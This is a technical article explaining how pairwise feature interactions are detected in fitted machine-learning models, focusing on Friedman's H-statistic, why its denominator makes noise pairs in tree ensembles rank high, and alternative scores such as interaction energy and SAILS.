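# Detecting pairwise interactions in fitted black-box models, and the false interactions that tree ensembles report

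## What an interaction is, and what makes a reported one false

Two features interact when the effect of one on a prediction depends on the value of the other. A feature is an input variable, such as the age of a car, and a prediction is the number that a model returns for one set of feature values. In a model without interactions, a change in one feature shifts the prediction by the same amount whatever the values of the other features, so an analyst can describe the model one feature at a time. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks are rarely this simple. People call them black boxes because their formulas are too long to read, so an analyst usually has to use their predictions to work out which features interact.

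*Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) describes how insurers can use such a model to find pairs of variables, such as vehicle age and vehicle brand, that should have their own term in a simpler tariff. The same procedure works for credit models. Geneticists search for interactions because the effect of a gene variant may depend on another variant or on the environment.

Detecting interactions involves a target function, a fitted model and a score. The target function is the unknown function that links the features to the expected response. The fitted model is the function a learning algorithm produces from a sample, which an analyst can query for predictions. The score is a number computed from the fitted model for each pair of features. An interaction can be present in the fitted model but absent from the target function, and a pair can have a high score even when its joint effect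 in the model is close to zero.

### The definition

The usual definition comes from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*. A function F has an interaction between x₁ and x₂ if the change in F that follows from a change in x₁ depends on the value of x₂. If there is no interaction, F splits into two parts, each of which lacks one of the two features:

F(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = g(x₁, x₃, …) + h(x₂, x₃, …)

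Both parts may contain all the remaining features in any combination. For a smooth function there is an equivalent condition on the mixed derivative. The pair interacts when

E[(∂²F / ∂x₁∂x₂)²] > 0,

where E is the average over the distribution of the features. In words, the slope of F in x₁ changes as x₂ moves, at least somewhere in the region where data occur.

Derivatives are no help with categories such as car brands, nor with tree models, whose predictions move in steps and have a slope of zero everywhere except at the jumps. There the analyst takes differences instead. Hold the other features fixed, pick two values a and a′ of x₁ and two values b and b′ of x₂, and compute

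F(a′, b′) − F(a, b′) − F(a′, b) + F(a, b).

This double difference is the effect of x₁ at b′ minus its effect at b. If it is zero for every choice of values, the pair does not interact.

A table with six predictions, which Gao and Sun use as an example, makes this concrete.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Effect of raising x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 130 | 60 |

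Raising x₂ adds 20 in the upper two rows and 60 in the bottom row. The double difference between the lower two rows is (130 − 70) − (110 − 90) = 40, so the features interact. If the last cell were 90 instead of 130, raising x₂ would add 20 in every row. Each prediction would then be the sum of 100, a part that depends on x₁ (0, −10 or −30) and a part that depends on x₂ (0 or 20). A function is additive if it is a sum of parts that each depend on one feature alone, and these parts are called main effects. The main effect of x₁ would not be a straight line, since the prediction would fall by 10 and then by 20, but curvature in a single feature is not an interaction.

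Interactions need not be products either. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, give the function sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁x₃, in which x₁ interacts with both x₂ and x₃, but x₂ and x₃ do not interact with each other. Three features can also have a joint effect that no sum of two-feature terms reproduces, as in the product x₁x₂x₃, and then all three pairs interact. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, write the function as a constant plus main effects, two-feature terms, three-feature terms and so on, with each term centred so that the decomposition is unique. Their general rule is that two features interact exactly when at least one term containing both is not zero.

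Interaction is easy to confuse with correlation. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* (Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with a hospital that needs a good ultrasound device and staff trained to use it in order to assess the health of a fetus correctly. The device is worthless without the training, so the two features interact. Trained staff and clean floors are correlated, because good hospitals tend to have both, but they do not interact, because the cleanliness of the floor does not change how training affects the diagnosis. Two independent features can also interact strongly.

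### How each kind of model can represent an interaction

A decision tree divides the data by conditions on one feature at a time, such as "age below 30", and returns a constant prediction in each of its final groups, the leaves. Sorokina and colleagues point out that two features can interact in a tree only if both occur on the same branch. A tree with a single split uses only one feature, so it cannot contain an interaction. But two features can share a branch without interacting. The additive version of the table above also needs a tree that splits on x₁ and then on x₂, but it is additive because the split on x₂ has the same effect, 20, in every group of x₁.

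A random forest averages many deep trees, each grown on a random resample of the rows. Each split can choose only among a random subset of the features, so the trees differ and their errors partly cancel. The double difference of an average is the average of the double differences, so a forest can contain less interaction than its trees do. Friedman and Popescu likewise note that when rules extracted from trees are summed, those that involve both features can combine to leave little or no interaction. Detecting an interaction therefore requires examining the predictions of the whole model, not just which features occur together in the trees.

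Gradient boosting adds the predictions of its trees instead of averaging them. It starts with a shallow tree, then repeatedly fits another tree to the remaining errors, often for hundreds of steps. XGBoost is a fast implementation. Tree size limits the interactions the model can contain. A tree with L leaves can split on at most L − 1 features along one branch, so a boosted model of two-leaf trees is a sum of main effects, however many trees it has. With larger trees, each step can add interactions.

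A feedforward neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, often the rectified linear function, which replaces negative values with zero. For example, if a unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), a small increase in x₁ raises its output by the same amount when the sum is positive but has no effect when the sum is negative. The effect of x₁ therefore depends on x₂, so the unit contains an interaction. A network is additive in two features only if it keeps them in separate units or the interactions in its units cancel.

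### Partial dependence and centred ICE curves

With a model of many features, a table like the one above would need a column for each combination of values. Partial dependence reduces this to one or two features by averaging over the others. To compute it for x₁, take the data set and write one chosen value, a, into the x₁ column of every row, leaving the other columns as they are. Ask the model for a prediction on each altered row and average the results. This gives the partial dependence at a:

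PD₁(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ F(a, other features of row i),

where N is the number of rows. Repeating the step for a range of values gives a curve. For two features the procedure writes a pair of values into two columns and produces a surface. If the two features do not interact, that surface is the sum of the two single-feature curves, up to a constant. Friedman's H-statistic measures how far a model departs from this.

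A single-feature curve, on the other hand, can hide an interaction completely. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, drew 1,000 observations from

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂·[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and all three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The response falls with X₂ at a slope of −5 when X₃ is negative and rises at a slope of +5 when it is not. They fitted boosted trees and plotted the partial dependence on X₂. The curve was almost flat, since the rising and falling halves of the data cancel, and a reader of the plot would conclude that X₂ does not matter.

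Goldstein and colleagues instead plot the model's predictions as a separate curve for each row, varying X₂ and holding the other features at that row's values. They call these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves. In the example, one group of curves goes up and the other goes down.

Curves from different rows can start at different heights because the other features have their own effects, and this can make it hard to see whether the curves differ in shape. Centring removes the differences in height by subtracting from each curve its own prediction at a common starting value, usually the lowest observed value of the feature, so that all curves begin at zero. If the function is additive in x₁, it has the form g(x₁) + h(other features), so the subtraction cancels h and every row yields the same curve, g(x₁) − g(start).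 If the centred curves differ, x₁ interacts with at least one other feature. In the six-cell table, the centred curve of x₁ runs 0, −10, −30 for rows with x₂ = 0 and 0, −10, +10 for rows with x₂ = 1. In the additive version, both curves run 0, −10, −30.

Goldstein and colleagues also applied the method to a clinical trial of 156 depressed patients who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence on treatment was flat, but the centred curves ranged from about −3 to +3 points on a standard depression scale, almost 20% of the observed range. Colouring the curves by marital status showed that, in the fitted model, married patients generally did better on cognitive therapy and unmarried patients on the drug. The spread of the curves alone does not show which variable interacts with treatment, or whether the interaction exists among patients or only in the model.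 Goldstein and colleagues treat the latter question separately.

Partial dependence on two features can also miss an interaction. In the function x₁x₂x₃, if x₃ averages zero over the data, x₁ and x₂ interact under the definition, but their partial dependence surface is flat. Gao and Sun define a pair's interaction on this averaged surface, so a moderate number of queries is enough to measure it, but their definition omits any interaction that the averaging cancels.

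### The scale of the output

Whether two features interact also depends on the units of the prediction. Models of yes-or-no outcomes often work in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. Suppose a model has two features with two values each and gives these predictions:

| | Log-odds, x₂ = 0 | Log-odds, x₂ = 1 | Probability, x₂ = 0 | Probability, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
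| x₁ = 0 | −4 | −2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| x₁ = 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

In log-odds, raising x₁ adds 2 in both columns, so the model is additive. In probabilities, the same change adds about 0.10 when x₂ = 0 and about 0.38 when x₂ = 1, so x₁ and x₂ interact. Both descriptions are correct. The interaction appears because converting log-odds to probabilities shrinks differences near 0 and 1.

With large samples, the choice of scale can determine whether a test detects an interaction. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) used data on about 300,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health database, to test whether genetic effects on height differ between the sexes. The interaction was highly significant in centimetres (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹) but not on the logarithm of height (p = 0.09). A variant that makes people 1% taller adds more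 centimetres to the average man than to the average woman, but it adds the same amount to the logarithm of height in both. Across 32 traits, the paper reports 188 significant interactions between genetic scores and sex, of which 23% disappeared under a logarithm and 46% under some power transformation.

Other interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the predictions. This happens when one feature reverses the direction of the other's effect. In the six-cell table, moving x₁ from 2 to 3 lowers the prediction if x₂ = 0 and raises it if x₂ = 1. Those two changes keep opposite signs on any such scale, so they can't be made equal.

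A pair can therefore be called false only on a stated scale, and not all studies use the same one. Gao and Sun use log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes, and Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) do the same when they simulate data with known interactions in *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses the predicted probability. Choosing a learner can also mean choosing a scale without noticing. A random forest for classification normally averages probabilities, while boosted classifiers usually add up log-odds, so their outputs need to be converted to a common scale before they are compared.

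### Where false interactions come from

A false interaction is a reported pair that does not interact in the target function. To locate the fault, Oh computed a pair score, an average of double differences, first on known target functions and then on models fitted to 3,000 noisy rows from each function. On the target functions, every pair without an interaction scored zero. On models fitted to additive targets, which have no interactions, the largest pair score averaged 0.069 standard deviations of the output for a random forest, 0.053 for XGBoost and 0.023 for a neural network. These scores are small, but a list of the "ten strongest interactions" includes the highest-scoring pairs however low their scores, so on additive data every pair it reported would be false.

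The error in that experiment comes from the learning algorithm. Part of it arises because the algorithm fits noise in its sample, and Gao and Sun observe that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair of features for this reason. The rest comes from approximating main effects poorly. If a tree model fits a smooth curve in one feature with splits that also involve a second, some of the main effect is spread over the pair. The noise will change with new data, but the approximation error may recur each time the same algorithm runs.

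Correlated features produce false interactions even in a model that predicts very well. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal throughout the data, then x₁² and x₁x₂ are nearly equal as well, so the additive form fits little better than the interaction. Correlation can also cause a true interaction to be attributed to the wrong pair of features, called a proxy pair, when the model uses a stand-in for one of the two features.

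The score can also be at fault, even when the fitted model is mostly sound. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* warns that the H-statistic becomes very large when two features have a weak total effect that consists mostly of interaction, because the statistic divides by that total. Oh's results include a clear example of the score failing. The H-statistic ranked only about 54% of the true pairs at the top of the list on the XGBoost models, and 15% on the neural networks. Other scores, averaged over predictions from the same models, ranked all of the true pairs at the top.

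These faults need different repairs, and not everyone counts proxy pairs as faults. Gao and Sun call an interaction real if the same algorithm, trained on independent rows, finds it again at a meaningful strength. A proxy pair can pass that test because the correlation is also present in the new rows. This may be acceptable to an insurer who wants a tariff that predicts well, but a geneticist who wants to know which of two neighbouring variants acts on a disease has to judge the pair against the target function.

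## How Friedman's H-statistic works and where it misleads

Friedman's H-statistic compares the joint partial dependence of two features with the sum of their separate partial dependences. If the features do not interact, the joint partial dependence equals that sum up to a constant. Friedman and Popescu introduced the statistic alongside RuleFit, a model that adds up simple if-then rules taken from small trees. An analyst can compute the H-statistic for any fitted model because it requires only the model's predictions.

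### The statistic for a pair

Let PD₁ and PD₂ be the partial dependences on x₁ and x₂, and PD₁₂ the joint one, each shifted so that its mean over the data rows is zero. Write PD(i) for the value at the feature values of row i. Then

H₁₂² = Σᵢ [PD₁₂(i) − PD₁(i) − PD₂(i)]² / Σᵢ PD₁₂(i)².

The numerator measures what remains of the pair's joint effect after subtracting the two separate effects, and the denominator measures the whole joint effect. The ratio is the share of the joint effect that the sum of the separate effects does not explain.

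1. For each row i, compute the joint partial dependence at that row's values of x₁ and x₂, averaging over all N rows.
2. Do the same with x₁ alone and with x₂ alone.
3. From each of the three resulting lists of N averages, subtract the mean of the list.
4. For each row, subtract the two single-feature values from the joint value and square the result. Divide the sum of these squares by the sum of the squared joint values.

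If the pair does not interact in the model, every difference in the last step is zero, even when the features are correlated. The differences can also all be zero when the pair does interact, because the averaging in the first step can cancel the interaction.

Published values may be H or its square. Friedman and Popescu plot H, while the R package *hstats* (Mayer, 2023) prints H² by default. The difference matters for small values, since an H² of 0.04 is an H of 0.2.

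The six-cell table from the previous section shows the arithmetic. Its predictions are 100 and 120 for x₁ = 1, 90 and 110 for x₁ = 2, and 70 and 130 for x₁ = 3. Suppose the model has no other features and the data contain one row for each cell. The joint partial dependence is then the table itself, PD₁ consists of the row means (110, 100, 100), and PD₂ consists of the column means (86.67 and 120). The overall mean is 103.33. Subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each cell and adding back the overall mean leaves the non-additive part:

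| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 6.67 | −6.67 |
| x₁ = 2 | 6.67 | −6.67 |
| x₁ = 3 | −13.33 | 13.33 |

The mean of the six squared entries is 88.9. This is the interaction energy, which is the numerator of H² divided by the number of rows. Its square root, 9.4, is the typical size of the non-additive part in the units of the prediction. The row means differ from the overall mean by 6.67, −3.33 and −3.33, with a mean square of 22.2. The column means differ from it by 16.67 in either direction, with a mean square of 277.8. The two add up to a main-effect energy of 300, so

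H² = 88.9 / (300 + 88.9) ≈ 0.23,

and H is about 0.48. Roughly a quarter of the variation in the table is interaction.

In this example the total variation splits exactly into main effects and interaction. Gao and Sun prove that this happens whenever the weight of each cell is the product of a weight for its row and a weight for its column. The non-additive part is then uncorrelated with both main effects, and

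H² = Δ / (M + Δ),

where Δ is the interaction energy and M the main-effect energy. Δ is also the squared distance from the table to the nearest additive table. Gao and Sun therefore evaluate the model on a grid of chosen values for each feature, and on such a grid H² always lies between 0 and 1.

### Why H can exceed 1

Friedman and Popescu evaluate the functions at the data rows instead of on a grid. When the features are correlated, the main effects and the non-additive part can also be correlated across the rows. They may partly cancel, enough that the joint effect varies less over the data than its non-additive part and the ratio rises above 1.

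Suppose a model returns (x₁ − x₂)², and the features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Up to constants, PD₁ is x₁², PD₂ is x₂², and the non-additive part is −2x₁x₂. Over the data, the non-additive part has variance 4(1 + ρ²) and the joint effect has variance 8(1 − ρ)², which gives

H² = (1 + ρ²) / (2(1 − ρ)²).

This is 0.5 for independent features, 2.5 at a correlation of 0.5, and about 90 at a correlation of 0.9. When the correlation is strong, x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in most rows, so almost all predictions are close to zero. But the two single-feature curves still vary widely, so the non-additive part has to cancel them.

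*hstats* attributes H values above 1 to partial dependence applying the model to combinations of values that do not occur in the data. In the example, PD₁ at x₁ = 2 includes rows where x₂ is −2 in its average, although at a correlation of 0.9 the two values almost never occur together. An H above 1 is therefore a warning about correlated features and should not be read as a share.

### One feature against the rest, and three features together

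Testing every pair is slow, so Friedman and Popescu begin with a statistic for whether a feature interacts with anything at all. Let PD₋₁ be the partial dependence on all features except x₁. To compute it at row i, keep that row's other features, insert every value of x₁ from the data in turn, and average the predictions. If x₁ has no interactions, the centred prediction F(i) is the sum of PD₁(i) and PD₋₁(i), so the statistic is

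H₁² = Σᵢ [F(i) − PD₁(i) − PD₋₁(i)]² / Σᵢ F(i)².

The denominator is the variation in all the predictions, which is the same for every feature, so an analyst can compare these values across features. In the pair statistic, the denominator changes from pair to pair.

If x₁ interacts with both x₂ and x₃, there may be two separate pairwise interactions or one joint effect of all three features. The statistic for three features distinguishes these cases:

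H₁₂₃² = Σᵢ [PD₁₂₃(i) − PD₁₂(i) − PD₁₃(i) − PD₂₃(i) + PD₁(i) + PD₂(i) + PD₃(i)]² / Σᵢ PD₁₂₃(i)².

Each main effect is part of two of the three pair surfaces, so subtracting all three removes it twice, and the terms with plus signs add it back once. The result is zero if main effects and pairwise interactions account for the whole joint effect.

These two forms can also detect interactions that the pair statistic misses. In the earlier example x₁x₂x₃, with independent features that each average zero, the surface for x₁ and x₂ is flat, so the numerator and denominator of H₁₂² are both zero and the ratio is undefined. In a fitted model both would be tiny, and their ratio could take almost any value. But H₁² and H₁₂₃² both equal 1 in the example, because the prediction consists entirely of the three-way interaction.

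*hstats* also computes a statistic for the whole model, which is the share of the variation in predictions that the main effects together leave unexplained. The example in its documentation is an XGBoost model of the logarithm of house prices, fitted to about 14,000 sales in Miami-Dade County with six features. The statistic is 0.10, so the six main effects together reproduce roughly 90% of the variation in the model's predictions. One of the strong interactions is between the age of a house and its distance from the ocean. In the fitted model, age affects the price less for houses near the ocean.

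### Cost and subsampling

The H-statistic evaluates each partial dependence function at all N rows, and each value is an average of N predictions, so one function takes N² predictions. Testing a single pair requires three functions, or 3N² predictions. Testing one feature against the rest requires two functions, or 2N² predictions, plus the N original predictions. *Feature Interaction* swaps the 3N² and 2N² counts, apparently by mistake.

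Pairs can share their single-feature curves, so testing all pairs of p features takes N² × p(p + 1)/2 predictions. With 100 features, that is about 126 billion for 5,000 rows and about 1.3 billion for 500 rows, the default sample in *hstats*. The package reduces the work further by computing the one-against-the-rest statistic for every feature, then testing pairs only among the roughly √p features that score highest. With 500 rows and 100 features, it would test the 45 pairs among the top ten, for a total of about 61 million predictions.

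Sampling rows saves time but makes the estimates less stable, because both the averages and the points at which they are compared change with each sample. *Feature Interaction* recommends repeating the calculation a few times to check whether the results are stable. Some published analyses use very small samples. In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) computed the statistic for all pairs in a boosted model with 14 features, using 30 random rows, in about 16 seconds on a laptop. For a random forest with 17 features, they used 20 rows and the calculation took 79 seconds. The *hstats* example needed about 2 seconds for six features on 500 rows, so run time depends heavily on how fast the model makes predictions.

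When there are many rows, evaluating on a grid takes fewer predictions than evaluating at the data points. Gao and Sun use 12 values per feature and average over 3,000 rows, so a pair takes 144 × 3,000 = 432,000 predictions, and the main effects come from the same table without any further predictions. Evaluating a pair at those 3,000 rows instead would take 27 million.

### Friedman and Popescu's artificial example

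To test the statistics on data with known interactions, Friedman and Popescu generated 5,000 rows with 100 independent features, each taking ten equally likely values from 0 to 0.9. The target function uses only the first eight features:

9 · exp(−3[(1 − x₁)² + (1 − x₂)² + (1 − x₃)²]) − 0.8 · exp(−2(x₄ − x₅)) + 2 sin²(πx₆) − 2.5(x₇ − x₈).

The first term is a three-way interaction. The second multiplies a function of x₄ by a function of x₅, so these two features interact. The other three features have only main effects, one of which is strongly curved. Friedman and Popescu added noise with half the standard deviation of the target function and fitted a RuleFit model. On a scale where a constant prediction has an error of 1, the model's error in estimating the target function was 0.18, compared with 0.43 for a version limited to main effects.

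They then applied the statistics in stages, each time subtracting the average value from refits to artificial data without interactions (a method described in a later section). Among the first ten features, x₁, x₂ and x₃ had strong interactions with other features, x₄ and x₅ had somewhat weaker ones, and x₆ to x₁₀ had none. The pair statistic linked x₁ only with x₂ and x₃, and x₄ and x₅ only with each other. The three-feature statistic linked x₁ and x₂ only with x₃. These interactions exactly match those in the target function.

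Friedman and Popescu also analysed data on 506 neighbourhoods in the Boston area, where the true interactions are unknown. In their model of house values, the number of rooms interacted with air pollution and with the pupil-teacher ratio. The share of lower-status residents interacted with pollution and with the distance to employment centres. They found no three-way interactions involving the number of rooms or the share of lower-status residents.

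The artificial example favours the H-statistic. The features are independent, the interactions are strong, and the coefficients give the eight relevant features about equal influence. Friedman and Popescu also advise testing only features that matter to the model, so their plots include only two of the 92 irrelevant features and none of the 4,186 pairs of irrelevant features. Later studies that computed H for every pair got much worse results because of H's denominator.

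### How the denominator changes the score

The product x₁x₂ shows the effect most simply. Let the two features be independent with variance 1 and mean c, and write x₁ = c + u and x₂ = c + v, so that u and v average zero. Then

x₁x₂ = c² + cu + cv + uv.

The terms cu and cv are main effects with a combined energy of 2c². The term uv is the interaction, and its energy is 1 whatever the value of c. Therefore

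H² = 1 / (1 + 2c²).

If c = 0, H² is 1 because the features have no main effects, only an interaction. If c = 3, H² is 1/19, or about 0.05. But the interaction is the same in both cases, because raising both features by one unit changes the prediction by one unit more than the sum of the two separate changes, wherever the data are centred.

The six-cell table behaves in the same way. Adding 100 to every prediction in the column x₂ = 1 strengthens the main effect of x₂ but leaves the double difference at 40 and the interaction energy at 88.9. The main-effect energy rises from 300 to about 4,467, so H² falls from 0.23 to 0.02. H depends on the shape of a pair's joint effect but not on its size, so dividing all six original predictions by 1,000 leaves H² at 0.23, even though the largest entry in the non-additive part is then only about 0.013.

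This can reverse the order of two pairs. Gao and Sun give the exact condition for H computed on a grid. Take a pair u with the larger interaction energy and a pair v with the smaller one, both above zero. H ranks v above u if and only if

Mᵤ/Δᵤ > Mᵥ/Δᵥ.

The condition follows from rewriting H² as 1/(1 + M/Δ), which depends only on the ratio of main-effect energy M to interaction energy Δ. If M were the same for all pairs, H and Δ would rank them identically. Pairs in real models rarely have the same M, since some features matter far more than others.

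Gao and Sun also show that a more accurate model does not necessarily solve the problem. Let four independent features take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, let the target function be 10x₁ + x₁x₂, and let the fitted model be

10x₁ + x₁x₂ + εx₃x₄,

where ε is a small error that shrinks as the model improves. The true pair, x₁ and x₂, has an interaction energy of 1 and a main-effect energy of 100, so its H² is 1/101. The false pair, x₃ and x₄, has an interaction energy of ε² and no main effects, so its H² is 1. This is true for every ε above zero, even one in a billion. The false pair stays at the top of the ranking until its effect is exactly zero, when its H² becomes undefined.

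The interaction energy doesn't have this defect, because the energy of the false pair shrinks with ε². Let the size of an interaction be the square root of its energy. Gao and Sun prove more generally that ranking by energy puts every true pair above every false one if the model's error on every pair's surface is less than half the size of the weakest true interaction in the target function. If that interaction has size d and no surface is off by more than e, then in the model a false pair has size at most e and a true pair at least d − e, which is larger when e is below d/2. The guarantee covers only interactions that remain after averaging over the other features. It also requires the model to be accurate over the whole grid, including combinations of values that seldom or never occur in the data.

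### Noise pairs at the top of the list

Fitted models contain many pairs that come close to Gao and Sun's example, in which neither feature has a main effect. A tree ensemble usually makes a few splits on irrelevant features because of noise in its sample, so the joint effect of two such features is tiny but rarely zero. If much of that effect is non-additive, H can be high.

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, came across this with a standard test problem that Friedman had devised in 1991:

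Y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise.

The data have ten independent features, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the last five do not affect the response. The only interaction is between x₁ and x₂. Greenwell and colleagues fitted boosted trees, with settings chosen by cross-validation, and computed H for all 45 pairs. The two highest scores belonged to pairs of irrelevant features, x₈ with x₉ and x₇ with x₁₀. The score for x₁ and x₂ did not stand out. Greenwell and colleagues reported the result as a surprise and did not explain it.

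Inglis and colleagues traced the fault to the denominator. They drew 1,000 rows from the same function, fitted a random forest, and used its predictions to compute the pair statistic with and without the division. Both versions detected the interaction between x₁ and x₂. With the division, many pairs among the five irrelevant features also scored high, but these false interactions mostly disappeared when the division was removed.

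Each of these demonstrations uses a single fitted model. Gao and Sun examined the effect on a larger scale with XGBoost models. One of their runs used F4, one of ten synthetic functions used as benchmarks in earlier papers on interaction detection. The run had 30 features and therefore 435 pairs, ten of which truly interact. Those ten pairs had the ten largest interaction energies, but only five of them were in the top 15 by H. The other ten in that list were pairs of irrelevant features with energies between 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, four to five orders of magnitude below the weakest true pair.

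The reversal condition explains this result. The false pairs on the list had main-effect energies 8 to 42 times their interaction energies, which corresponds to H² values from about 0.11 down to 0.02. The ratio was as high as 112 for the true pairs, which corresponds to an H² below 0.01, because their features also had strong main effects.

Other functions gave similar results. In 96 runs for which Gao and Sun recorded both scores, 88% of the false pairs in the top 15 by H joined two irrelevant features. They also compared each true pair with each false pair from the same run, making about 354,000 comparisons. The interaction energy ordered 99.4% of them correctly, and H reversed 7.5% of those. Because false pairs greatly outnumber true ones, this error rate can fill the top 15 with false pairs. In a run with 425 false pairs, 7.5% is about 32 pairs. Across their ranking benchmark, which the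 next section covers, removing the division raised the average share of true pairs in the top 15 from 0.48 to 0.88.

All three groups computed H for every pair. The staged procedure that Friedman and Popescu used, and that *hstats* automates, would probably have removed most of the noise pairs. Its first stage divides by the variation of all the predictions, so an irrelevant feature gets a low score and never reaches the pair stage. Even after screening, a strong interaction between features with large main effects can still rank below a weak one between features with small main effects.

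### Dropping or replacing the denominator

Friedman and Popescu's paper already contains a reply to this criticism. They write that the pair and three-feature statistics test whether an interaction is present in the model, and "do not necessarily reflect the importance of these effects" to the variation of the predictions. An interaction can be statistically clear and still have little influence. Analysts who want to find such interactions should keep the original denominator, they advise, and those who want only the influential ones should replace it with the denominator of the one-against-the-rest statistic:

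Σᵢ [PD₁₂(i) − PD₁(i) − PD₂(i)]² / Σᵢ F(i)².

This gives the interaction as a share of the total variation in the model's predictions. The denominator is the same for every pair in a model, so this measure ranks pairs in the same order as interaction energy does. In Gao and Sun's example, the true pair would score about 1/101 and the false pair about ε²/101, so the true pair would correctly rank higher.

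The reply fairly describes what H was meant to do, but it does not justify ranking pairs by H. A fitted model contains some interaction for nearly every pair, and a higher H is not stronger evidence that the interaction exists in the target function, as the false pair with an H² of 1 shows. To test whether an interaction is present, an analyst has to know what values H takes when the data contain no interactions, which is why Friedman and Popescu also refit the model to artificial data. Many users skip that step.

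Inglis and colleagues and *hstats* drop the denominator and report the square root of the interaction energy, which is 9.4 for the six-cell table. This value is in the units of the prediction, so a reader can judge whether it is large enough to matter. *Feature Interaction* recommends the same remedy, but its formula omits the division by the number of rows, so its values grow with the square root of the sample size. This does not change how pairs rank within one sample.

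Sources disagree on whether pairwise H values can be compared. *Feature Interaction* lists it as a strength that H has no units and is therefore comparable across features and even across models. *hstats* warns that pairwise values are difficult to compare because each has its own denominator, and that a negligible interaction can score high if both main effects are very weak. Both statements hold, but for different uses. In any model, a share of 0.5 means that two separate curves would miss half of the pair's joint effect. This helps in deciding whether a pair that matters needs a two-dimensional plot, but not in deciding which pairs matter.

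The interaction energy depends on the scale of the output, so values from a model of prices and a model of log prices are not comparable. Errors in the partial dependence also affect it. When Inglis and colleagues made x₄ and x₅ strongly correlated in Friedman's test problem, the undivided score showed a moderate interaction between them, although the target function has no interaction between those two features. Even with independent features, pairs of relevant features had slightly raised scores. Inglis and colleagues attribute this to the way forests pull predictions towards the average, since a forest cannot predict values outside the range of the responses it was trained on.

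Inglis and colleagues also found cases where the score and the plot disagree. In a boosted model of cervical cancer biopsies, a patient's number of sexually transmitted diseases and number of sexual partners had a moderate undivided score, but their joint partial dependence was flat, with no visible interaction. They computed the scores for this model on the sample of 30 rows, so sampling error may have contributed to the disagreement. They advise plotting the joint partial dependence of any high-scoring pair before drawing conclusions from its score.

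## Other ways to score feature pairs

The H-statistic and the interaction energy both measure how far a partial dependence surface departs from the sum of two curves. Other scores compare predictions differently, use a model's weights or derivatives, or require training a second model, so they differ in the information they need and the interactions they miss.

### Scores from predictions alone

Greenwell and colleagues score a pair by how much the influence of one feature varies with the value of the other. Their measure of influence is the standard deviation of the partial dependence values, which is zero if the curve is flat. The calculation for a pair has three steps:

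1. Fix x₂ at one of its values, let x₁ vary, and take the standard deviation of the joint partial dependence. Do this for every value of x₂.
2. Take the standard deviation of the resulting list.
3. Repeat both steps with the two features swapped, and average the two results.

If the features do not interact, changing the fixed value of x₂ only shifts the curve of x₁ up or down. The standard deviations in the first step are then all equal, and the score is zero. In the six-cell table, the two columns have standard deviations of 15.3 and 10.0, and the three rows have standard deviations of 14.1, 14.1 and 42.4. The standard deviation of the column values is 3.7 and that of the row values is 16.3, so the score is their average, 10.0.

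The score has no denominator, so a tiny joint effect gets a tiny score. It clearly identified the true pair, x₁ and x₂, on the boosted model for which two pairs of irrelevant features had the highest H values. Greenwell and colleagues got the same result with a small neural network fitted to 500 rows from the same test problem.

However, the score compares only how much the curves vary, not whether they rise or fall. Suppose two features each take the values −1 and 1, and the model returns x₁x₂. As x₁ increases, the prediction rises from −1 to 1 when x₂ = 1 and falls from 1 to −1 when x₂ = −1. Both curves have the same standard deviation, so the score is zero, even though the prediction is entirely interaction and the pair's interaction energy is 1.

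SAILS, which Heiß and colleagues published in June 2026, examines one feature at a time and also identifies the form of its interactions. It divides the range of that feature, say x₁, into intervals. For each data row in an interval, it moves x₁ from the lower edge to the upper edge while holding the other features fixed, then divides the change in the prediction by the interval's width. This gives the row's local effect, an estimate of the slope of the prediction with respect to x₁.

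If the intervals are narrow, the local effects of x₁ within one interval differ noticeably between rows only when x₁ interacts with another feature. Heiß and colleagues give the example x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, whose slope in x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. At a fixed x₁, only the 0.5x₂ term varies, and it comes from the interaction.

SAILS then fits an additive model to the local effects in each interval, with one smooth curve for each of the other features. The curve for x₂ describes how x₂ changes the slope in x₁, so a flat curve means the two do not interact in that interval. The method tests every curve for flatness, combines the p-values across intervals, corrects for the number of features, and reports the features whose corrected p-values are below 0.05. Heiß and colleagues call this a heuristic because the test assumes random errors, which local effects computed from a fixed function do not have.

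Comparing the curves for one feature across intervals gives the form of the interaction:

- If the curves are identical, the interaction is linear in x₁, as in 2x₁x₂².
- If they have the same shape but different heights, the interaction is a function of x₁ times a function of the other feature, as in x₁² exp(x₃).
- If the shape changes, the interaction is not such a product. An example is sin(πx₁x₄).

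A single curve can display either of the first two forms. For the third, SAILS sums the curves from successive intervals to reconstruct the joint effect and draws one line per interval.

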